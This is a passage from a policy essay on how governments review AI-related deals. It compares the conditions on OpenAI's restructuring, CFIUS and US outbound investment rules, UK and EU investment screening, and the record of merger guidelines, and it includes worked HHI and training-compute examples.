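- On safety and security questions, the new company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee stays with the nonprofit. It can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
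- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the new company, but may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as the directors.
- The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.

OpenAI already had written risk thresholds, but the attorneys general made sure that a committee had the discretion to overrule them and halt a release if the thresholds proved too permissive.

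Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed, OpenAI must also publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee must be available to meet the office twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the nonprofit's special voting rights. The office can hire experts to examine such changes at OpenAI's expense.

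None of these terms requires OpenAI to hand over safety test results or to report an incident by a deadline. OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission" at the meetings, so the office will learn about dangerous abilities mainly if it asks. But OpenAI had good reason to be candid during the review, because California's promise not to object depends on OpenAI not having left out any material facts.

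The conditions have weaknesses too. Not For Private Gain says the outcome is much better than the original proposal but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. When the deal closed, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, and that board decides which of its own members count as independent. The committee's powers depend partly on an unpublished document from September 2024. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* argues that the new controls are weaker than the nonprofit's former authority, though it adds that OpenAI had a string of scandals under the old structure. Public Citizen, another campaign group, had urged both officials in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* to reject a version of the plan outright. Negotiation got more than OpenAI first offered, but officials who negotiate usually have to settle for less than they could demand with a firm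 rule.

### Would a published list have included these conditions?

A list of criteria written for merger control almost certainly would not have included a rule that directors must ignore profits when they decide on safety, because such a rule has no obvious benefit for competition.

A list written for charities would have worked better. It could easily have required the nonprofit to keep its purpose, receive a fair price and have some independent directors. The Delaware Department of Justice says that Jennings focused from the start on the primacy of the safety mission, the nonprofit's control of the company, and fair treatment of the nonprofit. She could have published those as her criteria in October 2024 and probably lost nothing.

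A list drafted in spring 2024, however, could not have taken its detailed safety conditions from the document that sets out the committee's authority, which dates from 15 September 2024. It might have required, in general terms, a safety body that answers to no investor and can stop a release. But most AI developers have no charity above them to house such a body, so someone drafting criteria for the whole industry might well have left it out. The rule about directors also works only because OpenAI has a charitable mission for them to consider.

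A good list would therefore have included most of the officials' aims but few of the means they used. This is a stronger argument for discretion in setting conditions than for discretion in choosing the grounds for objecting to a deal.

The attorneys general had limited discretion, because they judged the plan against a public statement of purpose that OpenAI had written itself. Other governments could not easily copy this approach, because it depends on the developer being a charity. The attorneys general would not have had the same authority over Google or Meta.

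### What else officials can ask for

The first term in California's agreement concerns OpenAI's location, not safety. OpenAI will keep the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to move either one. The opening passages also say that the company will keep hiring in the state, expand its offices there and generate tax revenue.

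This is partly defensible. California can supervise an out-of-state charity only if the charity does business or holds assets there, so the attorney general has some reason to want warning of a move. That doesn't explain the passages about jobs and taxes, and Delaware's published list of commitments contains nothing similar. No public evidence shows that California gave up a safety condition to get these promises, but outsiders did not see the negotiations and cannot rule it out. Mellott and Ciric's warning about small local benefits applies here, even though the agreement also achieved something much larger.

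Officials can tailor conditions without having this much freedom. In October 2026 CADE approved American Airlines' purchase of about 8% of the Brazilian airline Azul, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Cade aprova participação minoritária da American Airlines na Azul mediante acordo*. CADE was worried about the investor's influence over Azul and its access to sensitive information. The companies' private contracts already contained many safeguards against this, so CADE negotiated an agreement that let it enforce them directly. The commissioner in charge said the restrictions went no further than protecting competition required. Under a similar limit, California could still have bargained over the safety committee as a way to protect OpenAI's mission, but it would have had to explain how the headquarters clause served that mission or leave it out.

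## The case for published criteria with a reserve power

Some people who find both earlier arguments partly right want governments to publish criteria that settle most deals and keep a reserve power over the few that the criteria miss. An investor buying a tenth of a small AI company could then look up whether it has to file and what would count against the deal. Officials could still step in if a cloud company and an AI developer formed a kind of partnership that the drafters hadn't anticipated.

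The invented costs used earlier to illustrate Kaplow's argument show when a reserve power is worth adding. Reviewing 40 deals under badly fitting criteria costs 64 units, of which 24 come from mistakes. Suppose that all the mistakes occur in four unusual deals. If the government reviews those four with discretion and applies its criteria to the other 36, the total falls to 48 units: 22 to set up both methods, 18 for the ordinary reviews and 8 for the unusual ones. Each extra deal that officials review under the reserve power adds 1.5 units, so the saving disappears once they use it on 15 deals, including the original four.

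Companies that officials will never call in for review also worry about the power. If the worry costs every company 0.3 units in legal advice and delay, the government loses its saving at the seventh use of the power instead of the fifteenth. Officials therefore have to use the power rarely, and companies have to believe that its use will stay rare.

### CFIUS and its open list

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), chaired by the Treasury, is a group of government departments that reviews foreign investment in American businesses. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control. It can also review smaller investments in businesses with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains certain rights, such as a board seat or access to technical information.

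Some of these deals require a filing. For the rest, the companies decide whether to file, knowing that CFIUS's power to call in a deal never expires, as Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* explains.

Congress listed the factors for these reviews in section 721 of the Defense Production Act. They include the country's ability to produce what its armed forces need, its lead in technologies that affect national security, the effect on critical infrastructure, and whether a foreign government controls the buyer. The list ends with any other factor that the president or the committee considers appropriate, in general or for a particular deal. In September 2022 President Biden issued an executive order telling the committee to look closely at supply chains, technological leadership (including in AI), patterns of investment across an industry, cybersecurity and Americans'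 sensitive data.

CFIUS then analyses the risk in three parts. If a foreign fund wants a stake in an AI developer, the threat is the chance that the fund, or a government behind it, has the means and the intention to misuse its position. The vulnerability is whatever would make misuse possible, such as poor protection of the developer's model files. The consequence is the damage to national security if the fund copied those files.

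A lawyer can use the published factors to work out which questions CFIUS will ask. They are less useful for predicting its decision, because Congress did not weight them and left the list open. In effect, the reserve power is one of the criteria, so officials can use it without announcing that they have gone beyond the others.

CFIUS's power over unfiled deals is easier to observe. In 2025 the Treasury investigated 90 of them, opened 62 official inquiries and formally requested nine filings, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Annual Report To Congress, CY 2025*. The committee handled 347 deals through filings that year, so it rarely had to request one. The power may still have a considerable effect, since many companies probably file because they know CFIUS could investigate them later.

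### The Known Investor Program

The Treasury has been trying to make CFIUS reviews easier for investors it already knows. It announced a fast track in May 2025, and in February 2026 it published 15 proposed eligibility criteria for what it calls the Known Investor Program, in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the government's official journal. An investor has to meet all of them:

- It must be foreign, have filed at least three deals with CFIUS in the past three years, with at least one reaching an acceptable end, and expect to file another within 12 months.
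- In the past five years, CFIUS must not have notified it in writing of a material misstatement or omission, a false certification, or a material breach of conditions.
- It must keep its distance from "adversary countries", which include China and Russia. It cannot have its headquarters, a director or a senior officer there, or appoint a national of one to either role. The government of such a country may not own more than 10% or choose a director, and no other single owner from one may hold more than 25%. No more than half its employees may work in these countries, and any factories or laboratories it has cannot all be there.
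- It must not appear on any of six American lists of restricted companies or people. Their members face the same limits on ownership and board rights as adversary governments. As far as it knows, the investor must also not use equipment from companies on three of the lists, or put such equipment into its products.

Investors check for themselves whether they meet these criteria, and CFIUS does not advise them on the answer. Those that meet them then fill in a long questionnaire, in which they name everyone who owns more than 5% of them, supply biographies of their directors and list the funds they have used for American investments. They also state which veto rights they usually ask for and how often they have exercised those rights in the past five years.

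Some of the questions suit AI deals well. CFIUS would ask how an investor's board representatives pass on what they learn from the companies they oversee, and whether the investor can access those companies' data, staff and systems. The investor certifies that its answers are complete and accurate, and CFIUS keeps them confidential. When the investor later files a deal, officials should need less time to understand who it is.

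Entry to the programme does not guarantee that CFIUS will clear a deal. The eligibility criteria cover the investor, and so mainly threat. Vulnerability and consequence depend on the company the investor wants to buy into. A pension fund might be harmless as the owner of a warehouse business but worrying with a board seat at a developer whose models can break into computer networks.

The benefits of the Known Investor Program are modest. Mondaq's *Treasury Advances CFIUS Known Investor Program And Requests Public Input* (2026) expects members to be less likely to face a second-phase investigation. Membership could also show a seller that CFIUS has already vetted the investor, which matters when rival American bidders need no CFIUS approval. But Cleary Trade Watch (2026) notes that the Treasury does not currently expect the programme to change the legal deadlines for reviews.

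Lawyers have two main doubts about the programme. Its scope and eventual benefits are still uncertain (Mondaq), so an investor has to hand over a great deal of information without knowing what it will get back. The programme will also favour established investors, according to Cleary Trade Watch, because a new fund from a close ally cannot join until it has been through CFIUS three times, however little risk it poses.

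The criteria are also rather blunt. One vice president with Chinese citizenship would disqualify a European fund, even if that person had lived in Paris for decades. The Chinese equipment maker Huawei is on one of the three lists, so a fund that knowingly had Huawei routers in even one office would apparently fail too. The Treasury seems aware of the problem, since it asked the public whether any criteria were too narrow or too hard to apply.

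The programme was still a pilot in September 2026, and Fitzgerald (2026), in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*, reported that the government expected to introduce it in 2027. In the same February notice, the Treasury said it was considering telling the public more about the kinds of risk that arise in certain deals and how companies can limit them before a review. This could help AI developers more than the fast track, because they would learn something about vulnerability and consequence.

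### Outbound investment and the AI thresholds

American rules on investment abroad rely much more on published criteria. Since January 2025 the Treasury has restricted American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. The rules sort deals into three groups. A prohibited deal is illegal unless the government grants an exemption. A notifiable deal is legal, but the investor must report it to the Treasury within 30 days of completing it. Everything else is outside the programme. There is no approval process, so investors must classify their own deals, as Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Issues Proposed Rule To Implement The COINS Act* (2026) explains.

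The current rule, the US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule* (2024), covers AI investments based on what a system is for and how much computation went into training it. Investors must notify the Treasury of a deal if the Chinese company develops a system trained with more than 10²³ computational operations. The deal is prohibited above 10²⁵ operations, or above 10²⁴ if the training data are mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Some uses are covered regardless of how much computation was used. For instance, the rule prohibits investment in a company that intends its AI for military use, and requires at least notification if the company intends its AI to control robots.

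In October 2026 the Treasury proposed replacing all of this with a flat ban on investment in companies that develop any AI system, with no thresholds and no notifiable group. (The proposal refers to "super intelligence" throughout, because a September executive order requires agencies to use that term for AI.)

Suppose an American venture fund wants to pay $10 million for 6% of a private Chinese start-up that makes customer-service software. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used to train a model as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. If the start-up trained a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, it used about 6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. The current rule allows the fund to invest but requires it to report the deal, while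 the proposal would make the deal illegal.

The next table changes the start-up's technology and assumes that no restricted use or listed company is involved.

| What the start-up has developed | Operations | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model: 1 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²² | Outside the programme | Prohibited |
| The model in the example | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Notifiable | Prohibited |
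| A model of the same size, trained mainly on DNA sequences | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| A large model: 300 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| An agent built on another company's model, which the start-up has not altered | None of its own | Outside the programme | Prohibited |

The change in the last row may affect the most companies. The current rule covers a company that uses someone else's model only if it substantially modifies that model. Under the proposal, adding to the model's capabilities would be enough, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026). Despite the ban, Americans could generally still buy publicly traded shares in the same companies.

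Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason for proposing to drop the computing thresholds: "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The current rule already required officials to reassess the thresholds periodically, much as supporters of scheduled revision recommend. The first reassessment ended with this proposal, less than two years after the thresholds took effect. This is good evidence that numerical criteria for AI can go out of date quickly.

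It is weaker evidence for open discretion, because the Treasury responded with a simpler rule. A flat ban is highly predictable but will stop some harmless deals, such as an investment in customer-service software. The Treasury could have chosen something narrower. The 2025 COINS Act, which put the programme into statute, allowed it to set technical limits for both notifiable and prohibited AI, as The National Law Review's *US Treasury's COINS Act Proposal Would Broaden AI Investment Prohibitions* (2026) notes. The public can comment until 7 December 2026, and the final rule is due by 13 March 2027.

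The Treasury would also lose some information under the ban. It received roughly 100 notifications of investments in chips and AI in about 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). Without a notifiable category for AI, the AI notifications would stop. According to *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026), Rhodium Group had expected the Treasury to begin with notification for biotechnology, so that it could learn about the risks before banning anything. Instead, the Treasury proposed broad bans there too.

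Small investors have reason to take the reporting duty seriously while it remains in force. In October 2026 the Treasury issued its first penalty under the programme, fining the company Amidi $200,000 for not reporting a $92,478 investment in the Chinese AI company Noematrix, according to Newsroom America.

### A reserve power to say yes

The outbound programme's reserve power works in the opposite direction from CFIUS's. Officials can exempt a prohibited deal, but they cannot prohibit one outside the published definitions just because it worries them. The COINS Act keeps the president's authority to grant exemptions in the national interest, according to Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026).

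That limit caused trouble when the American firm Benchmark Capital invested in Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Rhodium Group says the Treasury struggled to justify its review of the investment. A power to call in other deals would have given officials a firmer basis for that review. Instead, the Treasury has proposed wider definitions that would cover companies that a Chinese person can direct by contract and companies whose main business activities are in China, wherever they are headquartered.

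The proposal would also give officials some informal influence. For the first time, investors could ask the Treasury for non-binding feedback on a live deal, though the Treasury could decline to answer. If the Treasury told investors that it had assessed that a target may be working on restricted technology, they would have to consider that assessment. A fund would probably then drop the deal, even if it thought the Treasury was wrong. This influence could become a reserve power in practice, with no deadline and no formal decision to challenge.

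According to The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program* (2026), the Treasury would publish anonymised guidance on potentially prohibited deals and might create a public database of covered companies. Both would help investors who have never asked for feedback.

### The British and European designs

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 comes closest to the middle position. It requires companies to report listed types of deals and gives the government a separate power over the rest. It applies to British investors as well as foreign ones.

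Investors must notify the government and wait for approval before their holding in a company in one of 17 listed sectors passes 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes. A deal completed without approval has no legal effect.

AI is one of the 17 sectors, but the definition in the 2021 regulations covers only companies that research or develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cybersecurity. These were sensible concerns in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. It is unclear whether a company that develops a general-purpose language model would have to file because people can use the model for cybersecurity. In July 2025 the government consulted on changes to the definition, partly so that companies would not have to file merely because they use ordinary AI products or make small adjustments to them for internal use.

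The minister can also call in deals outside the compulsory list if they may create a risk to national security. This power covers purchases of assets, including intellectual property, and stakes of any size that bring material influence over a company's policy. Google's stake in Anthropic is capped at 14.99%. If Google bought the same share of a British developer, it would not have to notify the government, but the minister could still review the deal if the stake, together with a computing contract or board rights, gave Google material influence.

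Before using this power, the minister had to publish a statement explaining how he or she expected to use it. The statement describes three kinds of risk:

- Target risk comes from what the company or asset does, and how someone could use it to harm national security.
- Acquirer risk comes from the buyer's past behaviour, its other holdings and its ties to hostile governments or organisations.
- Control risk comes from how much influence the buyer would gain.

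These three risks resemble CFIUS's three-part analysis, but they treat the buyer separately from the control it would gain, which is useful for AI partnerships. A cloud company with a good record might present little acquirer risk, but a contract that let it delay a model's release would raise the control risk. The minister normally expects to find all three risks before calling in a deal, but has not ruled out acting on fewer.

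The call-in power makes it safer to narrow the compulsory list. If Britain stops requiring filings from companies that merely use AI, and one of them turns out to matter, the minister can still review its sale. Brazilian lawmakers made much the same bargain when they raised their merger thresholds. British ministers call in few of the deals they hear about, so most companies that file get a quick answer.

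The EU's revised screening regulation requires every member state to screen foreign investments in a minimum set of sensitive areas, including AI, semiconductors and quantum technology. The rules also cover foreign investors that act through a subsidiary inside the EU. Each country can screen additional sectors. National governments make the final decisions, but other governments and the European Commission can comment on a deal. An investor buying an AI developer with offices in three EU countries will therefore know to expect reviews, but it may have to satisfy three governments with different views of the risk.

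### Keeping the reserve power small

A reserve power can make published criteria almost worthless if officials use it whenever they dislike the result of applying the criteria. Governments can guard against this with deadlines, a named decision-maker, written reasons and a demanding burden of proof. The table shows how far each system uses these safeguards.

| Safeguard | CFIUS | US outbound programme | UK | EU framework |
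|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a decision | 45 days for a review and 45 for an investigation, plus 15 for the president | None, because there is no approval process | 30 working days to decide on a call-in; then 30 more, with a possible 45 extra and further time by agreement | National governments must set time limits |
| Limit on calling in old deals | None for unfiled deals | No call-in power | Six months after the minister learns of the deal, and five years after completion unless filing was compulsory | Varies by country |
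| Named decision-maker | Only the president can block a deal | The Treasury secretary or the president grants exemptions | A minister | National authorities |
| Written reasons | The president announces a decision but need not explain it in detail | Anonymised guidance, if the proposal takes effect | The minister publishes a summary, without sensitive material | Governments must publish their grounds for screening |
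| Burden of proof for blocking a deal | Credible evidence that the investor might threaten national security, and no other adequate law | Investors must work out whether their own deal is legal | A risk to national security on the balance of probabilities, and a necessary and proportionate remedy | National law decides, within common principles |

Deadlines are weaker than they look. Mondaq reported that lapses in government funding stopped CFIUS's clock for more than 120 days in 2025. Companies can also restart the process by withdrawing a filing and resubmitting it when time is running out. According to The National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*, they withdrew 61 of 207 full notices in 2025 and refiled 51 of them. Companies agree to this, but if they don't, CFIUS may recommend that the president block the deal.

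The time limit on reviewing old deals matters especially for AI partnerships, because their computing contracts can run for a decade or more. CFIUS could review an investment that was never filed even in the contract's final year, but once it has cleared a deal, it generally cannot reopen the case unless the companies misled it or seriously broke their conditions. Companies therefore have a strong reason to file early, even where the law does not require it. Britain offers more certainty to companies that do not file, but a minister who learns of a worrying partnership late may have no power to act.

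Naming a decision-maker gives voters and legislators someone to hold responsible. This works less well in the United States than the law suggests. Only the president can block a deal, but officials settled most of the serious cases in 2025 through negotiation, so the president usually did not have to decide. The president issued only two prohibition orders that year, while CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions at the end of it.

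Written reasons let outsiders see whether officials relied on a published factor or on something new. Britain's summaries do this to some extent, though they are short and often describe the risk in general terms. A 2014 court ruling lets an American company obtain the unclassified evidence against it, but that does little to help later investors.

None of these investment-screening systems requires stronger evidence when officials go beyond their published concerns. British ministers apply the same legal test to a listed deal and to one they call in. CFIUS can rely on its open-ended final factor under the same standard as its other factors. To keep a reserve power limited, a government could require officials to show that an unlisted danger was likely to cause serious harm and that no published criterion covered it.

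Such a burden might defeat the purpose of the power, because the evidence on a new AI danger will often be thin at first and officials might fail to prove the cases the power was meant for. Britain handles this better by requiring more evidence as the consequences grow. The minister needs only a reasonable suspicion to call in a deal, but must meet the higher standard in the table to block it or impose final conditions. A government could keep that low bar for opening a review and apply the extra burden only to a final decision based on an unlisted danger.

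It could also require officials to add the new danger to the published criteria within, say, six months of acting on it. The first company affected would be surprised, but later ones would know about the concern before signing a deal. CFIUS has no such duty, so a new factor can decide one deal and remain unknown to the next investor.

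## Does publishing criteria make decisions predictable? The record of merger review

Britain is a good test of whether published criteria make decisions predictable, because it reviewed mergers with very open discretion for almost thirty years and then switched to a narrow competition test. American authorities have published numerical thresholds since 1968, so their record shows what more precise criteria can add.

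### Britain narrows its test

Under the Fair Trading Act 1973, a minister chose which mergers to refer to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, an expert panel that asked whether a deal would operate against the public interest. The panel had to weigh every matter it thought relevant. The Act named some of these matters, including competition, consumers' interests, exports and the spread of jobs around the country, but did not rank them.

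There were published criteria of a kind, but a company planning a takeover didn't know whether its case would be decided on prices, exports or the effect on a factory in Wales.

In 1984 the UK minister responsible, Norman Tebbit, announced that he would refer mergers for investigation "primarily, but not exclusively," on competition grounds. Ministers still referred a small proportion of deals for other reasons, including some in which foreign state-owned companies bought British ones, and companies still found it hard to predict when the government would block a merger. In October 1991 the government added that state ownership would not by itself justify a referral. This account comes from the UK's contribution to the OECD's *Public Interest Considerations in Merger Control* (2016), which draws on an article by two senior CMA officials.

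Parliament put the competition test into law with the Enterprise Act 2002. Independent authorities now decide ordinary cases, and a minister can intervene only on listed grounds. By 2016 these were national security, media plurality (having enough separately controlled news sources) and the stability of the financial system. Parliament has to approve any new ground. British officials listed ten interventions between 2004 and 2012. Six concerned national security, three concerned the media and one concerned a bank.

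CMA officials concluded that merger control had become more transparent and predictable, and warned that broader public-interest grounds would expose it to lobbying and short-term political pressure. The CMA had an interest in that conclusion, since the reform had given its predecessors much of their power. Its officials also gave no figures for how often companies had correctly predicted decisions before and after 2002. But the legal scholar Andreas Stephan, whom they cite, also thought the old system was hard to predict, and asking a much narrower question very likely made decisions more predictable.

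It's harder to say how much of the improvement came from the criteria. Decisions also moved from ministers to independent authorities in most cases, and officials published fuller analysis. Any of these changes could have made the results easier to predict. Publication alone can't explain the improvement, because the 1973 Act was public too.

### Exceptions made in a hurry

The short list of grounds on which a minister could intervene in a merger grew quickly during the banking crisis of 2008. When Lloyds proposed to buy HBOS, a struggling rival bank, the minister intervened to protect financial stability, which was not yet one of the grounds. The order adding it took effect on 24 October 2008. On the same day, the Office of Fair Trading reported that the merger could be expected to lessen competition substantially. The minister let it proceed without an in-depth investigation, having decided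 to do so before the new ground was in force.

A lawyer who had read the Act that August would have predicted this case wrongly. Critics called it a cautionary tale and said such interventions encourage lobbying. The British officials replied that the government had dealt with an extraordinary emergency without suspending merger law altogether. Both points seem fair. Surprises are rarer because Parliament must approve new grounds, but that does little to help a company whose deal prompts one. Nandy's willingness to add a ground for streaming during the Paramount case raised the same problem.

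Even when the relevant ground is already on the list, the result may be hard to predict. When News Corp bid for the broadcaster BSkyB, a lawyer could have predicted that media plurality would matter, but not how the case would end. News Corp owned 39% of BSkyB and proposed in 2010 to buy the rest. The European Commission cleared the deal on competition grounds, but Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, recommended a full investigation into media plurality. Instead of ordering one, the minister negotiated with News Corp over possible promises. Then news of the phone-hacking scandal at News Corp's British newspapers broke, the company withdrew its promises and the minister referred the deal for a full investigation. News Corp abandoned the bid two days later.

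### Who decides in 75 countries

Other countries have combined criteria and decision-makers in many ways. *Accommodating Public Interest Considerations in Domestic Merger Control* (Reader, 2016) compared the merger laws of 75 of them.

| How the law admits public-interest grounds | Countries |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 9 |
| Only through separate rules for particular sectors | 19 |
| As an exception to the competition test | 19 |
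| As an exception, with separate sector rules as well | 14 |
| As part of the test for every merger | 9 |
| As part of the test for every merger, with separate sector rules as well | 5 |

Of the 75 countries, 61 either exclude the public interest or confine it to exceptions and particular sectors. Reader concluded that most countries still give it a restricted role.

Politicians have kept more control than this suggests. Of the 66 countries that consider the public interest, 21 leave the decision to the competition authority, 21 to politicians and 9 to a sector regulator, and the other 15 split it between two bodies. Reader found that only 25 of the 66 decision-makers were independent of government, and that even 8 of the 21 competition authorities were not.

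Countries that consider the public interest only in exceptional cases have tended to let politicians decide those cases (16 countries, against 8 that leave them to competition authorities). Where the public interest is part of every review, competition authorities decide in 7 countries and politicians in 3. Britain after 2002 fits the first pattern, with experts deciding ordinary cases and a minister deciding the exceptions.

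Reader's evidence on certainty is indirect. He expected countries with a strong rule of law to define public-interest grounds narrowly, because they value consistent decisions. He tested this with the World Bank's governance ratings, which run from 0 to 100 and cover the rule of law and political stability, among other things. He found a statistically significant link between these ratings and how countries frame the public interest, though not a simple one. The median rating was between 80 and 90 for countries with no public-interest grounds and for those with exceptions alone. It was between 40 and 50 both for countries that weigh the public interest in every merger without separate sector rules and for those that rely only on sector rules. No country rated 90 or above weighed the public interest in every merger.

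This fits the idea that well-governed countries prefer narrow grounds, but it doesn't show that narrow grounds make decisions predictable. A well-governed country might decide consistently under almost any wording, and Reader did not measure how well companies could predict its decisions.

He also warned that a statute may not show how officials behave, and gave Tebbit's policy as an example. British practice changed in 1984 although nobody amended the 1973 Act, so a comparison of statutes would have missed the change. Governments can also bargain outside the statute. Reader noted that when the American drug company Pfizer bid for AstraZeneca, the British government sought commitments from Pfizer, although no law required the negotiations.

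### Half a century of American guidelines

American merger guidelines have been far more precise than anything Britain had in 1973. The Justice Department published the first in 1968, listing the market shares at which it would ordinarily challenge a merger. In 1982 it adopted the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market split equally among 100 companies scores 100.

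Suppose five companies have 30%, 20%, 20%, 15% and 15% of a market:

- Before any merger, the HHI is 900 + 400 + 400 + 225 + 225 = 2,150.
- If a company with 20% buys one with 15%, their combined 35% contributes 1,225, where separately they contributed 625. The HHI rises by 600. (A quicker method is to double the product of the two shares: 2 × 20 × 15 = 600.)
- After the merger, the HHI is 2,750.

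Under the 2023 guidelines, officials presume that a merger is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 and either leaves the HHI above 1,800 or creates a company with more than 30% of the market. This merger would do all three. The companies can still argue that it would do no harm, perhaps because new competitors could enter easily.

The thresholds have changed several times. The table applies each version to another market, in which six companies have market shares of 25%, 20%, 15%, 15%, 15% and 10%, and one of the companies with 15% buys the one with 10%. The HHI rises by 300, from 1,800 to 2,100.

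| Guidelines | Main threshold | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | The top four companies hold about 75% or more, and one with at least 15% buys one with at least 1% | The department would ordinarily challenge it |
| 1982 | HHI above 1,800, with a rise of more than 100 | The department would be likely to challenge it |
| 1992 | HHI above 1,800, with a rise of more than 100 | Presumed harmful |
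| 2010 | HHI above 2,500, with a rise of more than 200 | Not presumed harmful, but likely to get close scrutiny |
| 2023 | HHI above 1,800, with a rise of more than 100 | Presumed harmful |

A company could therefore have worked out its position in any of these years, but an answer from 2022 would have been out of date by 2024. Merger criteria are still quite stable compared with AI policy. Reason's *Meet the New FTC—Same as the Old FTC* notes that the FTC and the Justice Department first issued joint guidelines in 1992 and have revised them only three times since.

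The 2023 version stayed in effect after a change of president. In February 2025 the FTC's new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced that the agency would keep it, partly to give companies stability and predictability, according to Axinn's *2023 Merger Guidelines Continue in Effect*. The acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division made a similar announcement, and both called the guidelines "not perfect", according to Reed Smith's *New FTC and DOJ leadership somewhat surprisingly sticks with 2023 Merger Guidelines*. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that they were still in use in the third quarter of 2026.

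The new leadership kept the guidelines, but the law firm Axinn expected it to make different enforcement decisions and to accept remedies more readily. The guidelines allow this because, as Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* (2025) explains, they describe the agencies' priorities and methods but do not bind the agencies.

Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery shows how far officials can disagree even when they all consider competition. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes the American reviews. The Justice Department closed its investigation in June 2026, saying that the merger was unlikely to harm competition. Twelve state attorneys general sued to block it the next month, then settled in September in return for promises that included releasing 30 films a year in cinemas. The European Commission required Paramount to leave a joint venture, while the CMA asked for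 nothing. Differences between national markets explain some of this, but not the disagreement between the Justice Department and the states, which were both looking at the United States.

### What an accuracy figure would mean

The most direct test of predictability would be to use the published criteria to predict past merger decisions and count how many predictions were right. Such figures are hard to find, and a high one could easily mislead, because authorities clear the great majority of mergers.

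Suppose officials review 1,000 deals and block or impose conditions on 30. Someone who predicts that every deal will go through unconditionally is right 97% of the time without reading the criteria. A lawyer who reads them flags 60 deals as risky, and officials block or impose conditions on 20 of those. The lawyer has raised 40 false alarms and missed 10 deals, so is right only 95% of the time. But the lawyer's advice is much more useful, because one in three of the flagged deals is blocked or subjected to conditions, against 3 in 100 overall.

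A good study would therefore report how many of the troubled deals and how many harmless ones the criteria flagged. It would also account for deals that companies dropped or redesigned after taking advice. If lawyers can easily spot a hopeless merger, their clients may never propose it. A large share of the deals that officials review would then be close calls, and the criteria would look less useful than they were.

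Economists have more often studied which factors are associated with decisions to intervene. Pauline Affeldt, Tomaso Duso and Florian Szücs studied European Commission decisions between 1990 and 2014. They found that after the EU reformed its merger policy in 2004, the Commission's assessments depended less on market shares and concentration and more on barriers to entry and foreclosure, the risk that a merged company would cut its rivals off from supplies or customers. A lawyer who predicted later decisions from pre-reform cases would probably have given market shares too much weight.

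### Market shares in AI

The American thresholds are only as reliable as the market shares used to apply them, and shares in AI are unusually hard to measure. An official could compare developers by revenue, number of users or how much text their models process. The choice matters a great deal because people may make heavy use of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without paying their developers.

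Suppose the five companies in the first example sell access to AI models. If the official also counts open-weight models that customers run themselves, and this doubles the size of the market, each company's share halves. The merger now adds 2 × 10 × 7.5 = 150 to the HHI, a quarter of the earlier figure. The original companies contribute 687.5 after the merger. If ten open-weight developers split the other half of the market equally, they add 250, which brings the HHI to 937.5, and the presumption of harm no longer applies. If a single open-weight developer holds that half, it adds 2,500, which brings the HHI to 3,187.5, and the presumption still applies.

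The merger is the same in each of these calculations. The published threshold gives a clear answer only after officials have defined the market, and the companies will argue for a broad definition.

Computing power raises a different problem, because the largest suppliers are also large users. Google rents out data-centre capacity and also uses its own to build Gemini. Counting only the capacity it rents out may underestimate its power over developers with no other supplier, while counting all of it includes capacity that no customer can rent. Long contracts add to the problem, since a new developer can't use capacity that Anthropic has already reserved into the 2030s.

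Market shares are even harder to calculate for talent, because researchers aren't sold and there are no sales to divide. Officials could count all AI engineers instead, but a deal for a few people who know how to run a very large training project would involve only a tiny share of the total. If officials counted only the leading researchers, they would need to agree on who those were. A startup's revenue is no better a guide, since the people and intellectual property that Levi emphasised in the Inflection case may be worth a great deal before the company sells much.

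Partnerships also fit the index badly, because the basic calculation treats two companies as either entirely separate or entirely merged. Suppose a cloud company's own models have 20% of a market and it buys a 14% stake in a developer whose models have another 15%. The HHI rises by 600 points if officials treat the two as one company, but doesn't change if they treat them as separate. The 2023 guidelines discuss minority stakes but give no number for them.

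In its response to the EU's consultation on the EU's own guidelines, the International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre, opposed adding such partners' shares together unless there is concrete evidence that the link removes most of the competition between them. This is a sensible safeguard against exaggerating small stakes, but it would also require regulators to judge influence, which a numerical threshold was supposed to avoid.

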